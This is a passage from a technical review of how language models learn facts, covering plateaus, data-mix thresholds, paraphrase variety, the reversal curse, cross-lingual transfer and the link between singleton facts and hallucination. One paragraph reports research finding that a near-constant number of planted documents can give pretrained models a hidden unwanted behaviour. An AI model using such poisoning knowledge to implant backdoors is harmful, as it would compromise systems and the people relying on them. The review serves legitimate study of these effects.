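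### Why recall can appear suddenly

A smooth curve averaged over many facts can hide long periods in which a model gains no usable knowledge. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on synthetic biographies and found three phases. A model first learns which values are common overall, such as how often each city appears as a birthplace. Its performance at predicting attributes then plateaus at the level of an ideal model that knows these frequencies but nothing about any individual. It begins to learn who was born where only after this plateau.

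The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. Each person came up less often in a larger population, so recall began after roughly the same number of exposures per person. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that a model may need several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the attributes belong to that person.

Zucchet and colleagues also found a mechanical cause of the plateau. Until attention connects the person's name to the position where the model predicts the birthplace, the error in that prediction spreads over irrelevant words and hardly changes how the model processes the name. They tested this by training a new model while replacing its attention patterns with those of another model from different points in its training. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from the first thousand steps were worse than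 those of an untrained model, because the early model attends to the words for the attribute ("was born in") and gives little attention to the name.

If some people appear much more often than others, the plateau is shorter, because the model can use the common ones to learn the general skill of looking up a name. But it then sees the rare people less often and takes longer to learn facts about them. The best results came from changing the mix of people during training.

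This kind of plateau probably matters little when a well-trained model learns a new fact, because the model has already learned to use a name to retrieve facts. That would explain why Chang and colleagues' invented facts became more probable from the first exposure.

Recall can also jump abruptly when facts are mixed with other text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of synthetic biographies and ordinary web text. A model with 410 million weights, trained on a mixture that included 1.28 million biographies, recalled almost none of them when they made up 30% of the text or less, but 80% of them when they made up 40%. When the mixture was held fixed and model size increased, recall stayed near zero up to some size and then rose quickly to more than 60%. The jump also appears in the model's prediction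 error, so it is not just a product of scoring answers as right or wrong.

Even when biographies make up 30% or 40% of the training text, each one is a tiny part of it because there are so many. In a smaller experiment, with 320,000 biographies and a model of 70 million weights, recall began to improve only when biographies made up more than 30% of the text. At 30%, each biography takes up about a millionth of the text.

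Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues extended the smaller model's training to 512 billion tokens. By then each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, three times as many as should have been enough, but recall was still near zero. The model also had enough capacity by Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, since a model of this size could hold 140 million bits and the biographies contain less than 20 million.

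### Competing for capacity

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating a trained model as something that uses a limited capacity as well as possible. Suppose biographies make up a share $r$ of the text, and each fact has a frequency $p$ within that share. Spending one more bit of capacity on facts lowers the average prediction error by $rp$. If the error on web text falls with capacity $M$ as $C + AM^{-\alpha}$, one more bit spent on web text lowers the average error by $(1-r)A\alpha M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. It is worth storing the facts only when

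$$rp > (1-r)\,A\alpha M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

A small model does best to use all its capacity on general patterns in web text, because it still has a lot to gain from them. As the model grows, each additional bit of capacity used on web text helps less, until a bit used on facts helps more. In this simple case, every fact has the same value per bit, so once one fact is worth storing, they all are, and recall rises suddenly.

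For a small $r$, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is then

$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Gu and colleagues tested this prediction with 10,000 biographies that appeared at very different frequencies. They predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the error on web text alone and measured 1.15, which means a model twice as large can learn facts about 2.2 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact appears, although the slope varied between model families.

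The argument also implies that leaving out some of the biographies can help, because the model then sees the rest more often. Training the 410-million-weight model on half of the 1.28 million biographies raised its accuracy from near zero to 37%, but training it on 62.5% of them left accuracy near zero.

Forgetting could also produce a threshold, since a smaller share means longer gaps between exposures. But in the run with 3,000 exposures, each biography came up about every 170 million tokens, and Chang and colleagues estimated that gains last for 2.8 billion tokens even with small batches. Their model was 100 times as large and may have forgotten more slowly, so the comparison favours the capacity argument but isn't decisive. The main weakness of the capacity argument is its assumption that training finds the best possible use of the weights, since real training may fall well short of that.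 The argument alone also isn't enough to predict how many steps a model needs once a fact is above the threshold.

Real facts differ in frequency and difficulty, so a model trained on ordinary text wouldn't start recalling them all at once. Gu and colleagues expect each fact to have its own threshold. The average curve can therefore be smooth even if the model learns each fact suddenly.

### What counts in real text

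Before researchers could control exposures well, they estimated them from the training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) took questions from standard quizzes and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models with up to 176 billion weights were much more likely to answer correctly when many such documents existed, and the study found evidence that the documents caused the difference. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the study estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

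Counting the documents that mention both names in a fact overstates how often a model is exposed to it. An article about the election of 1860 can mention both Abraham Lincoln and Kentucky without stating that he was born there, but the count still includes it. If only one in ten such documents states the fact, 1,000 documents amount to 100 exposures. Gaber and colleagues suggest this overcounting may be one reason why studies of natural text find much slower learning than their own experiment did.

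Mentions of an entity are also hard to count. "Buffalo" can be a city, a football team or an animal, and a document about the team may only call it "the Bills" or "the team". *LMEnt* addresses this with a version of English Wikipedia in which software has linked each mention of a person, place or thing, including many pronouns and descriptions, to an entry in Wikidata. Precision stayed above 97% when retrieving passages about an entity through these links, but fell as low as 27% when searching for any of its names. The project trained models with 170 million to 1 billion weights on the corpus, so it could match what they learned to the passages they had seen.

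The number of passages that mention both subject and answer predicted correct answers better than page views or the count for either one alone. Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for rarer facts. This would be expected if most of those rarer facts appeared too few times for any of these models to learn, though the study did not test that explanation.

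However, frequency alone did not determine which facts the models learned. *LMEnt* compared a 1-billion-weight model's answers every 20,000 training steps. The model learned 8% of facts that appeared in one to ten passages, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than 1,000. Some of the correct answers about rare facts may be lucky guesses, since a person's name often suggests their country. Some of the forgetting may be noise, because the model's answer about a fact it barely knows can switch between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the next.

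The wording of passages may also affect how well a model learns a fact. In *LMEnt*, the model was more often right about frequent facts when a larger share of the passages named both the subject and the answer, instead of using "he" or "the 47th president". For the rarest facts there was no such difference, because all of the passages named both. This is only a correlation, and *LMEnt* did not test whether replacing pronouns with names improves learning.

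### The count or the share

How many exposures a fact needs depends on the rest of the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by mixing the biographies a model was meant to learn with biographies of other people. The target biographies made up one-eighth of the text and appeared 100 times each. The rest were drawn from 100 million other people, most of whom appeared no more than once. Adding them cut the amount of target knowledge stored by a factor of up to 20. A model with 100 million weights that could have stored 1.9 million people would then store only about 85,000. Even with 1,000 exposures per person, the amount stored was lower by a factor of 1.3 than with 100 exposures and no other text.

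The useful biographies' one-eighth share of the text can't explain the loss by itself. There was no loss at the same share when the other seven-eighths came from only 1,000 people, repeated over and over. The harm came from a steady supply of new details that the model couldn't learn. These can't have filled up the weights, because the model learned next to nothing from them. More likely, they kept changing the weights without leaving anything useful behind. Adding a special token to the start of each useful biography reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold, so the model could learn to treat the two kinds of text differently.

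Other evidence seems to show that only the number of exposures matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and studied how many planted documents it took to give a model a hidden, unwanted behaviour. The number needed stayed nearly the same, even though the planted documents' share of the data fell by a factor of about 40.

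A constant count and a frequency threshold can both hold, because the models grew along with the data. With Gu and colleagues' measured exponent of 1.15, the threshold frequency would fall about 35-fold from the smallest of these models to the largest. The data grew about 43-fold, so the required number of documents would rise by only a quarter. This calculation does, however, apply a law fitted to biographies to something quite different.

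Planted documents also have an advantage over biographies because they all teach the same behaviour, whereas Gu and colleagues' models had to learn hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts at once. The near-constant number of planted documents needed to teach one behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a fixed number of mentions is enough for an ordinary fact.

The two accounts differ more when the model stays the same size and only the data grow. If the threshold is a frequency that depends on model size, the number of exposures a fact needs rises in proportion to the data. A fact that just reaches the threshold with 1,000 exposures in 100 billion tokens would then need 10,000 in a trillion.

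## Which repetitions count

The hundredth copy of a sentence teaches a model much less than a new statement of the same fact would. Repeating one sentence mostly teaches the model to complete that sentence. Whether it can also answer questions about the fact depends largely on how varied the exposures are. Some exposures add almost nothing because they state the fact in a different language from the question or in the opposite order.

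### One biography or five

The clearest evidence comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies of invented people. In the simplest version of the data, each of the 100,000 people had one biography, with its six sentences always in the same order, from birth date to work city. A model with 124 million weights was trained on each biography about 540 times, until it could predict the attributes in the text with more than 99% accuracy. After finetuning on questions about half of the people, it correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half. A model more than five times as large also failed after 1,350 passes.

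Allen-Zhu and Li then gave each person five biographies, varying the wording, the order of the sentences or both. The length of training stayed the same, so the model saw each of the five about 108 times instead of seeing a single biography 540 times.

| Biographies per person | Correct answers about held-out people |
|---|---|
| One, standard order | 9.7% |
| One, shuffled order | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded, standard order | 41% |
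| Five, same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

Changing the order helped more than changing the words. But a single shuffled biography was worse than one in the standard order, probably because the standard order puts the birth date directly after the name. The birth date was the only attribute the model could often retrieve from a single standard-order biography, with 33% correct.

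To find out where the model encoded each attribute, Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. They ran biographies through the pretrained model and checked how early a probe could predict each attribute. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word before the company's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. When the model had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

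The first model had learned to predict the employer from everything that came before it. In effect, it had learned that a person who was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton and studied communications at MIT works at Meta. This works well for predicting the training text, but the question "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains only the name. When the sentences come in a different order each time, only the name always precedes the employer, so training ties the employer to the name.

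Two further tests support this explanation. In one, the birth date always came before the birth city while other parts of the biography changed position, and probes predicted the city much better once the date had appeared. In the other, the model received only a person's name, and the accuracy of probes in predicting that person's attributes closely matched the finetuned model's accuracy in answering questions, across all versions of the data.

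### Repeating a query or varying it

Xu and colleagues found the same effect with real data and a pretrained model. Their task was matching search queries to web pages, where different queries for one page work like different wordings of one fact. They used 3.8 million pages with at least 16 known queries each, and in two training runs they presented every page 16 times at the same points in training. In one run they repeated two queries per page eight times each, and in the other they used 16 different queries once each.

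They then tested the 0.6-billion-weight model on new queries for the same pages. It ranked the right page first for 12.0% of these queries before this training, 18.6% after the repeated queries and 30.6% after the varied ones. Much of the advantage came from new queries that resembled one of the 16 training queries, but variety also raised accuracy from 6.8% to 14.0% on those that resembled none.

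Too much repetition undid some of what the model had learned. In the larger experiment with 32 million pages, going from two exposures per query to 16 greatly improved recall for the training queries, but accuracy on new queries fell from 17.9% to 14.5%, barely above the 13.7% the model had scored before training on any of these pages. A model with 14 billion weights reached 22.1% on new queries after two exposures. Repetition can therefore make up for a smaller model only if users ask in the exact words used in training.

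Chang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, since reworded and word-for-word repetition had produced about equal gains by the time they stopped inserting passages. But they used only ten exposures per passage, which may be too few for a model to become dependent on one wording. They also started from partly pretrained models, which had probably learned from other facts how to connect information to a name.

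### Practice with other facts

Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether varied exposure to some facts helps with others. They added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, and gave each of them five reworded and shuffled biographies. The original people still had one shuffled biography each, and the finetuning questions were only about celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. In a similar experiment with more natural biographies, adding text from Wikipedia and books instead of celebrities didn't fix the low accuracy. In other variants, the benefit shrank when the two groups' biographies followed different formats.

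Questions in the training data can have a similar effect. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, although each person had only one biography. However, questions made up 80% of that training text, far more than in a normal corpus. The model first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies.

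Jang and colleagues' experiment with invented capitals shows that this kind of practice teaches a model how to respond to a type of request. Their model needed practice with several forms of request before it could complete list entries for new capitals, but the practice didn't have to contain true information. After practising with countries paired with the wrong capitals, the model completed an average of 68% of requests in two forms it had never trained on. After practising with currencies, it completed 94%, compared with 1% for a model that had seen only statements.

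The kind of variety in the training text therefore matters. When Jang and colleagues wrote 5% of the new facts as requests, the model completed list entries for 38% of the facts that appeared only as statements. When they used the same share for reworded statements instead, it completed 0.3%. The last few words before the answer mattered most. Across 16 forms of request, accuracy rose from 2% when only the last word before the answer matched the training sentence to 97% when the last four did.

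Jang and colleagues also produced the effect without changing the text. While the model trained on ordinary statements, they shifted its hidden state just before the answer towards the state that another form of request produces. They then removed the shift and tested the model with a form of request they had not used to construct the shift. Accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after normal training and 10.0% after a random shift. The internal state in which a model learns a fact therefore affects which questions can later retrieve it.

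Practice didn't carry over to every form. After practising with five forms, the model completed only 17% of sentences that began "X's capital is". Models with better pretraining may need less practice. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights completed 60% of the list entries without this practice, while the smaller and older Pythia model completed none.

### Facts learned in one direction

A model can be trained on many wordings of a fact and still fail to answer an obvious question about it if every wording puts the two halves of the fact in the same order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) finetuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. For celebrities whose descriptions always came first, the largest model named the right person 96.7% of the time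 when new prompts gave the description, but it gave the right description only 0.1% of the time when prompts gave the name. For celebrities whose names always came first, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time from the name and never gave the right name from the description.

Models trained on facts with the name before the description didn't learn the reverse even weakly. Given the description, they assigned the correct name no higher log-probability than a random name in any of 12 training runs across four model sizes. Adding other facts that appeared in both orders didn't help, nor did using a dataset more than ten times as large. Models could reverse a fact, though, when it was in the prompt.

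Next-token training explains much of this. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) sets out, such models predict each token only from the tokens before it. For a sentence that links $A$ to $B$ with the relation $r$, training raises

$$\log P(A) + \log P(r \mid A) + \log P(B \mid A, r)$$

The reverse question needs the probability of $A$ given $B$, which doesn't appear in this sum. The model could in principle calculate it, since $P(A \mid B)$ is proportional to $P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$, but it would have to compare every possible $A$ before writing its first word. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a gradient step on "A is B" may add information about $B$ to the model's representation of $A$. Adding information about $A$ to the representation of $B$ wouldn't lower the loss on that step, even though it would be useful later.

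The same asymmetry appears with real people. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name a celebrity's parent, it answered 79% of the questions correctly. Given the names of the parents it had correctly identified, it could name the celebrity for only 33%, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data, and GPT-4 may have been trained to avoid questions about private individuals. But Llama models without that training to avoid questions had the same gap.

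Later work shows that the failure depends on what the model is trained to predict. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, finetuned Gemma 3 on sentences that each followed a copy with some words hidden. When the name was hidden, the model had to predict it with the description already in view. Trained this way, the model correctly answered 45.0% of reverse questions about the invented celebrities, without training on any reversed sentences about the people in the test. When the researchers never hid the name, accuracy fell to zero.

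This still didn't give the model one fact it could use in both directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the activations for a fact with those for its reverse and found them far apart. When they moved from a fact to its reverse, a linear probe couldn't distinguish the change in activations from the change seen when moving to an unrelated fact. The model seems to have stored two separate entries, although a linear probe could miss a more complicated connection between them.

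Training on reversed text also helps. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used each training text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, because many facts are rare and even the whole internet won't state all of them in both orders.

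A stranger remedy needs no reversed facts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They proved that, in a one-layer transformer, training only on forward facts leaves all possible answers to the reverse question tied, and that adding these sentences makes the correct answer score highest. The proof relies on the idealized assumption that the model represents a relation and its inverse as exact opposites. In practice, the method raised a 1-billion-weight model's success on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%. The reversal curse is therefore a strong tendency of ordinary training that next-token models can partly overcome.

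Models can fail to reverse a fact even when they can handle the inverse relation. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on invented families. After training on "A is the father of B", a model could answer "Who is the son of A?" with more than 95% accuracy under good conditions. Answering that question requires relating "father" to "son", but the question keeps A before B. Performance dropped sharply when questions reversed the order, and training on both orders reduced the problem.

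Current large models still do worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that this gap disappeared when the models could choose from a list of answers. They conclude that models have the information but fail to recall it. In their tests, letting a model reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that it had encoded but couldn't state directly, with especially large gains on reverse questions and rare facts.

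However, a model could answer the multiple-choice questions using only the direction it learned. If "Tom Cruise" is among the options, the model can recall his mother and check whether her name matches the one in the question. Reasoning could help in the same way, by letting the model propose candidates and check each one. Such methods make the reversal curse less of a problem in practice, but they don't show that seeing a fact in one order teaches it in the other.

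### Exposures in another language

An exposure can also count for very little if it is in a different language from the question. Gaber and colleagues measured this with their invented facts by training models on equal amounts of text in two languages. They divided the 2,048 facts into 16 groups, one for each combination of 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in one language with the same choices in the other. They then fitted a linear equation to the accuracy on each fact in language $A$:

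$$\text{accuracy in } A \approx c + b_A n_A + b_B n_B$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of exposures in the two languages, and $c$ is the estimated accuracy without any. The slope $b_A$ estimates how much accuracy rises per exposure in the language of the test, and $b_B$ how much it rises per exposure in the other one. The value of a foreign exposure, as a percentage of a native one, is

$$100 \times \frac{b_B}{b_A}$$

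Gaber and colleagues averaged this score over both directions. In models with 360 million weights, the average was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. With 7 billion weights, it was 5.9% for English and Arabic.

These percentages only approximate how much an exposure in one language is worth in another, because the regression fits a straight line while accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of exposures. With counts of 0, 20, 100 and 1,000, each slope mainly reflects how far accuracy at 1,000 exposures exceeds accuracy at the three lower counts. If 1,000 English exposures raised accuracy in English by 50 percentage points, a score of 0.9% would mean that 1,000 Arabic exposures raised it by less than half a point. Noise can push the score slightly below zero, so 0.9% is best read as almost no benefit.

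English and Arabic differ in grammar, script and much else, so Gaber and colleagues repeated the experiment with two copies of English. They doubled the model's vocabulary, giving every token a twin with a different number. Half of the training text used the original tokens and half used their twins, so the two copies had the same words, spelling and grammar but no tokens in common. The score was −2.6% with 360 million weights and −1.5% with 7 billion. It was −0.1% even when both copies contained the same documents, apart from the invented facts.

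Separate tokens are therefore enough to stop knowledge from carrying over. Each token has an embedding, the vector the model starts from when processing it. When twin tokens shared 20% of their embedding, the score was 8.6%, and when they shared half, it rose to 82.7%. When the twins had identical embeddings only at the start of training, the score was 78.6%, because training then made the embeddings diverge.

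For real languages, Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English translation while keeping the Arabic grammar and word order. This raised the smaller model's score from 0.9% to 12.6%, and the same method raised the score for Russian from 1.9% to 23.3%. For a large gain, the shared tokens had to have the same meaning in both languages. The score was 3.0% with a shuffled dictionary and −0.3% when Arabic was written in Latin letters without translation. Mixing translated words into ordinary documents reached only 2.2%.

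Most of the gap between English and the translated Arabic remained, so separate tokens can't fully explain it. Separate tokens may matter less for languages that share many words. When Allen-Zhu and Li added French translations to their biographies, accuracy rose to about 40%, possibly because the names of people, companies and universities look much the same in French and English.

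## Facts seen once and confident errors

A model that has seen a fact too few times often gives a wrong answer instead of responding "I don't know". A plausible false statement given as fact is called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

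The number of singletons, facts that appear exactly once in the training data, helps predict how often a model makes confident errors. The connection is indirect, because most of the predicted errors are about facts that never appear in the data.

### Estimating what the data lack

The prediction starts from the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. In a sample of $n$ observations, such as $n$ statements of people's birthdays, the share that occur exactly once estimates the probability that the next observation will be new.

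To see why, suppose the observations arrive in random order. The last one is new only if nothing else in the sample matches it, which makes it a singleton. Any of the $n$ observations could have come last, so the chance that the last one was new equals the share of singletons. In symbols, if fact $i$ has probability $p_i$, the expected share of singletons and the expected probability of something new are

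$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n}$$

which are almost equal when $n$ is large.

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays. Of these, 20 million are about people whose birthday appears only once, and the other 80 million are about 2 million celebrities, whose birthdays appear 40 times each. The singleton rate is the share of statements whose fact appears only once, which here is 20%. (As a share of people, it would be 91%.) About one in five further statements from the same source would give the birthday of someone the corpus doesn't cover.

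### From missing facts to errors

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses this estimate to prove a lower bound on errors. A model that predicts text well has to produce new facts about as often as its source does. In the example, about a fifth of the birthdays it generates should therefore be for people outside the corpus. The model has no data on those birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, so nearly all of that fifth will be false.

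Their simplest bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the singleton rate. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in the source. Miscalibration measures how far the model is from meeting this condition. The third term is small when false possibilities vastly outnumber true ones, as they do for what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. For birthdays the term is 300/364, or 0.82, so this version of the bound gives no information about them.

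Kalai and colleagues' later version does work for birthdays, and it also allows for questions and for the answer "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \delta - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where the error rate is the share of the model's responses that are wrong, $s$ is the singleton rate, $\delta$ is the miscalibration, $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays) and $N$ is the number of training examples. A training example answered with "I don't know" doesn't count as a singleton.

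For the 100 million birthdays, the lower bound on the error rate is 0.20 − $\delta$ − 0.005 − 0.015, so a calibrated model gets at least 18% wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated learning method does almost this well, with an error rate of at most 20.1% here. With a million statements and the same singleton rate, the lower bound falls below 8% because the sampling-error term is much larger.

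The proof of this version turns the model into a classifier that judges whether statements are true. The test is half true statements from the source and half random errors. The classifier accepts a birthday if the model gives it a probability above 1/364. A calibrated model that knows nothing about a person gives each date a probability of 1/365, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. In the example, people outside the corpus make up a fifth of the test, and half of the statements about them are true, so the classifier misjudges 10% of the test. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus small terms, which here gives a minimum of about 20%.

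Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. If a model generates its more confident statements more often than the source does, lowering their probabilities slightly would improve its predictions, so training pushes those probabilities down. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound applies to the overall error rate for a type of fact, and it doesn't show that a model fails to learn any particular singleton. A model that remembered every birthday in the corpus would be subject to the same bound, because its errors would all be about people outside the corpus. The evidence that models rarely recall a fact after one exposure comes from experiments on how the effect of that exposure fades. Because of this fading, a real model can also be wrong about facts that appear two or ten times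 in its data, so its error rate may be well above the singleton rate.

The proof also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning nothing else in the data helps to predict them. This excludes arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. Invented titles of books and articles are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, but Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to produce them, because a real title usually appears several times in the data. They suggest that limited capacity may contribute to these errors.

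A model can also avoid errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would then predict text very poorly. Developers can therefore reduce hallucination after pretraining if they accept worse calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that this often fails because most tests reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%.

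Real models can also be more confident than the ideal guesser in the proof. Zucchet and colleagues tested small models on invented people who were not in their training data. Just as the models left the learning plateau, they began to make confident wrong predictions about these people instead of falling back on overall frequencies. They were still less confident about these people than about those in the training data, which might help developers teach models when to abstain.

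### Repeating examples on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by varying the share of singletons in training sets. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Hallucination could rise more slowly than the singleton rate without violating the bound because miscalibration also rose. When they finetuned the older language models T5 and GPT-2 on invented biographies, more singletons again led to more hallucination.

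Because the bound subtracts miscalibration, making a model overconfident about true statements might reduce its errors. Miao and Kearns tested this on a small T5 model with a singleton rate of 28%. They trained it normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times. The share of false statements it generated fell by about 40%. Its accuracy when completing prompts about particular people stayed roughly level, whereas with ordinary training it kept improving. The repetition seems to have made the model more often generate statements it had learned well, without teaching it more facts.

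The results for GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chat models, are less encouraging. Repeating examples late in training increased hallucination, and repeating them at the start reduced it by only 8–10%. Doing both didn't help any of the models. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts too often. The experiments show that developers can trade calibration for fewer false statements, but not how to do it reliably.

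### Singletons and discovery

A high singleton rate may also have a benefit. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that a scientific discovery, like a hallucination, is a statement that doesn't appear in the training data. Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave almost no room for discovery, because they treat all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. In science, known patterns make some of them more plausible than others. If each plausible candidate has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true, then the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations among them satisfies

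$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \le \frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{hallucinations}} \le \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

If every candidate has a one-in-ten chance of being true, a model should produce nine hallucinations for each discovery.

Uzunoglu and colleagues finetuned two open models to name a material from its elements, some of its properties and a description of its crystal structure that left out which atom was where. The training materials came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. A training example counted as a singleton if no other example had the same combination of elements. With 16 attempts per material, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b named 21.3% of the new materials when none of its training examples were singletons, 22.5% when half were, and 27.8% when all were. In a task about small changes to DNA sequences, discoveries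 also increased with the share of singletons.

The increase disappeared when the researchers repeated the later part of training three or five times, and this repetition made the models less well calibrated at high singleton rates. For materials from the same version of the database as the training data, more singletons led to more discoveries but also more hallucinations. For the newer materials, almost everything the model proposed was absent from its training data, and more singletons increased the share of proposals that were correct.

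More singletons could simply mean more varied training data. To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues kept the number of examples at 10,000 and the number of element combinations at 5,000, and discoveries still increased with the singleton rate. However, raising the rate also changed how the other examples were distributed. With no singletons, each combination had two examples, but with 40% singletons, the remaining 6,000 examples covered only 1,000 combinations. The experiment therefore rules out the number of combinations as the cause, but not other differences in the training data. Singletons in this study are also kinds of material, not individual facts, so the benefit may come from training on a wide range of cases rather than from seeing facts once.

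### Finetuning on facts the model does not know

Finetuning can cause a different kind of hallucination, in which a model gives wrong answers about facts it used to know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted quiz questions by whether Google's PaLM 2 could already answer them. They tried each question with ten prompts, collected 17 answers per prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then finetuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on questions not in the mixture.

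The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Its test accuracy was highest after five to ten passes over the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, it made more errors elsewhere. Gekhman and colleagues summarized this with a regression:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

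Here $|D|$ is the number of training examples, $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, and accuracy is a percentage. If half of the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by about four points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The damage was much greater when all of the examples were unknown. For facts that the model had always answered correctly before finetuning, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell for types of question that didn't appear in the finetuning data. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model was probably learning to give answers that its knowledge didn't support. When they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", further training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the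 model answered, though it answered only 56% to 59% of the questions it was given.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues confirmed the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). In the smallest model, accuracy on known facts reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. When they left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy stayed stable. They argue that the main cause is forgetting, because learning a new fact disturbs what the model has stored about similar names.

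To test this, they taught a model 10,000 invented places and the countries they were in. They made some names from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and used random identifiers for others. Before finetuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

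| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Mixed names with two parts made random | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Mixed names with one part made random | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Names mixed from real ones | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million invented places, the drop was 39 points for mixed names but no more than 4 for random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so neither a general habit of answering nor a lack of space can easily explain the difference.

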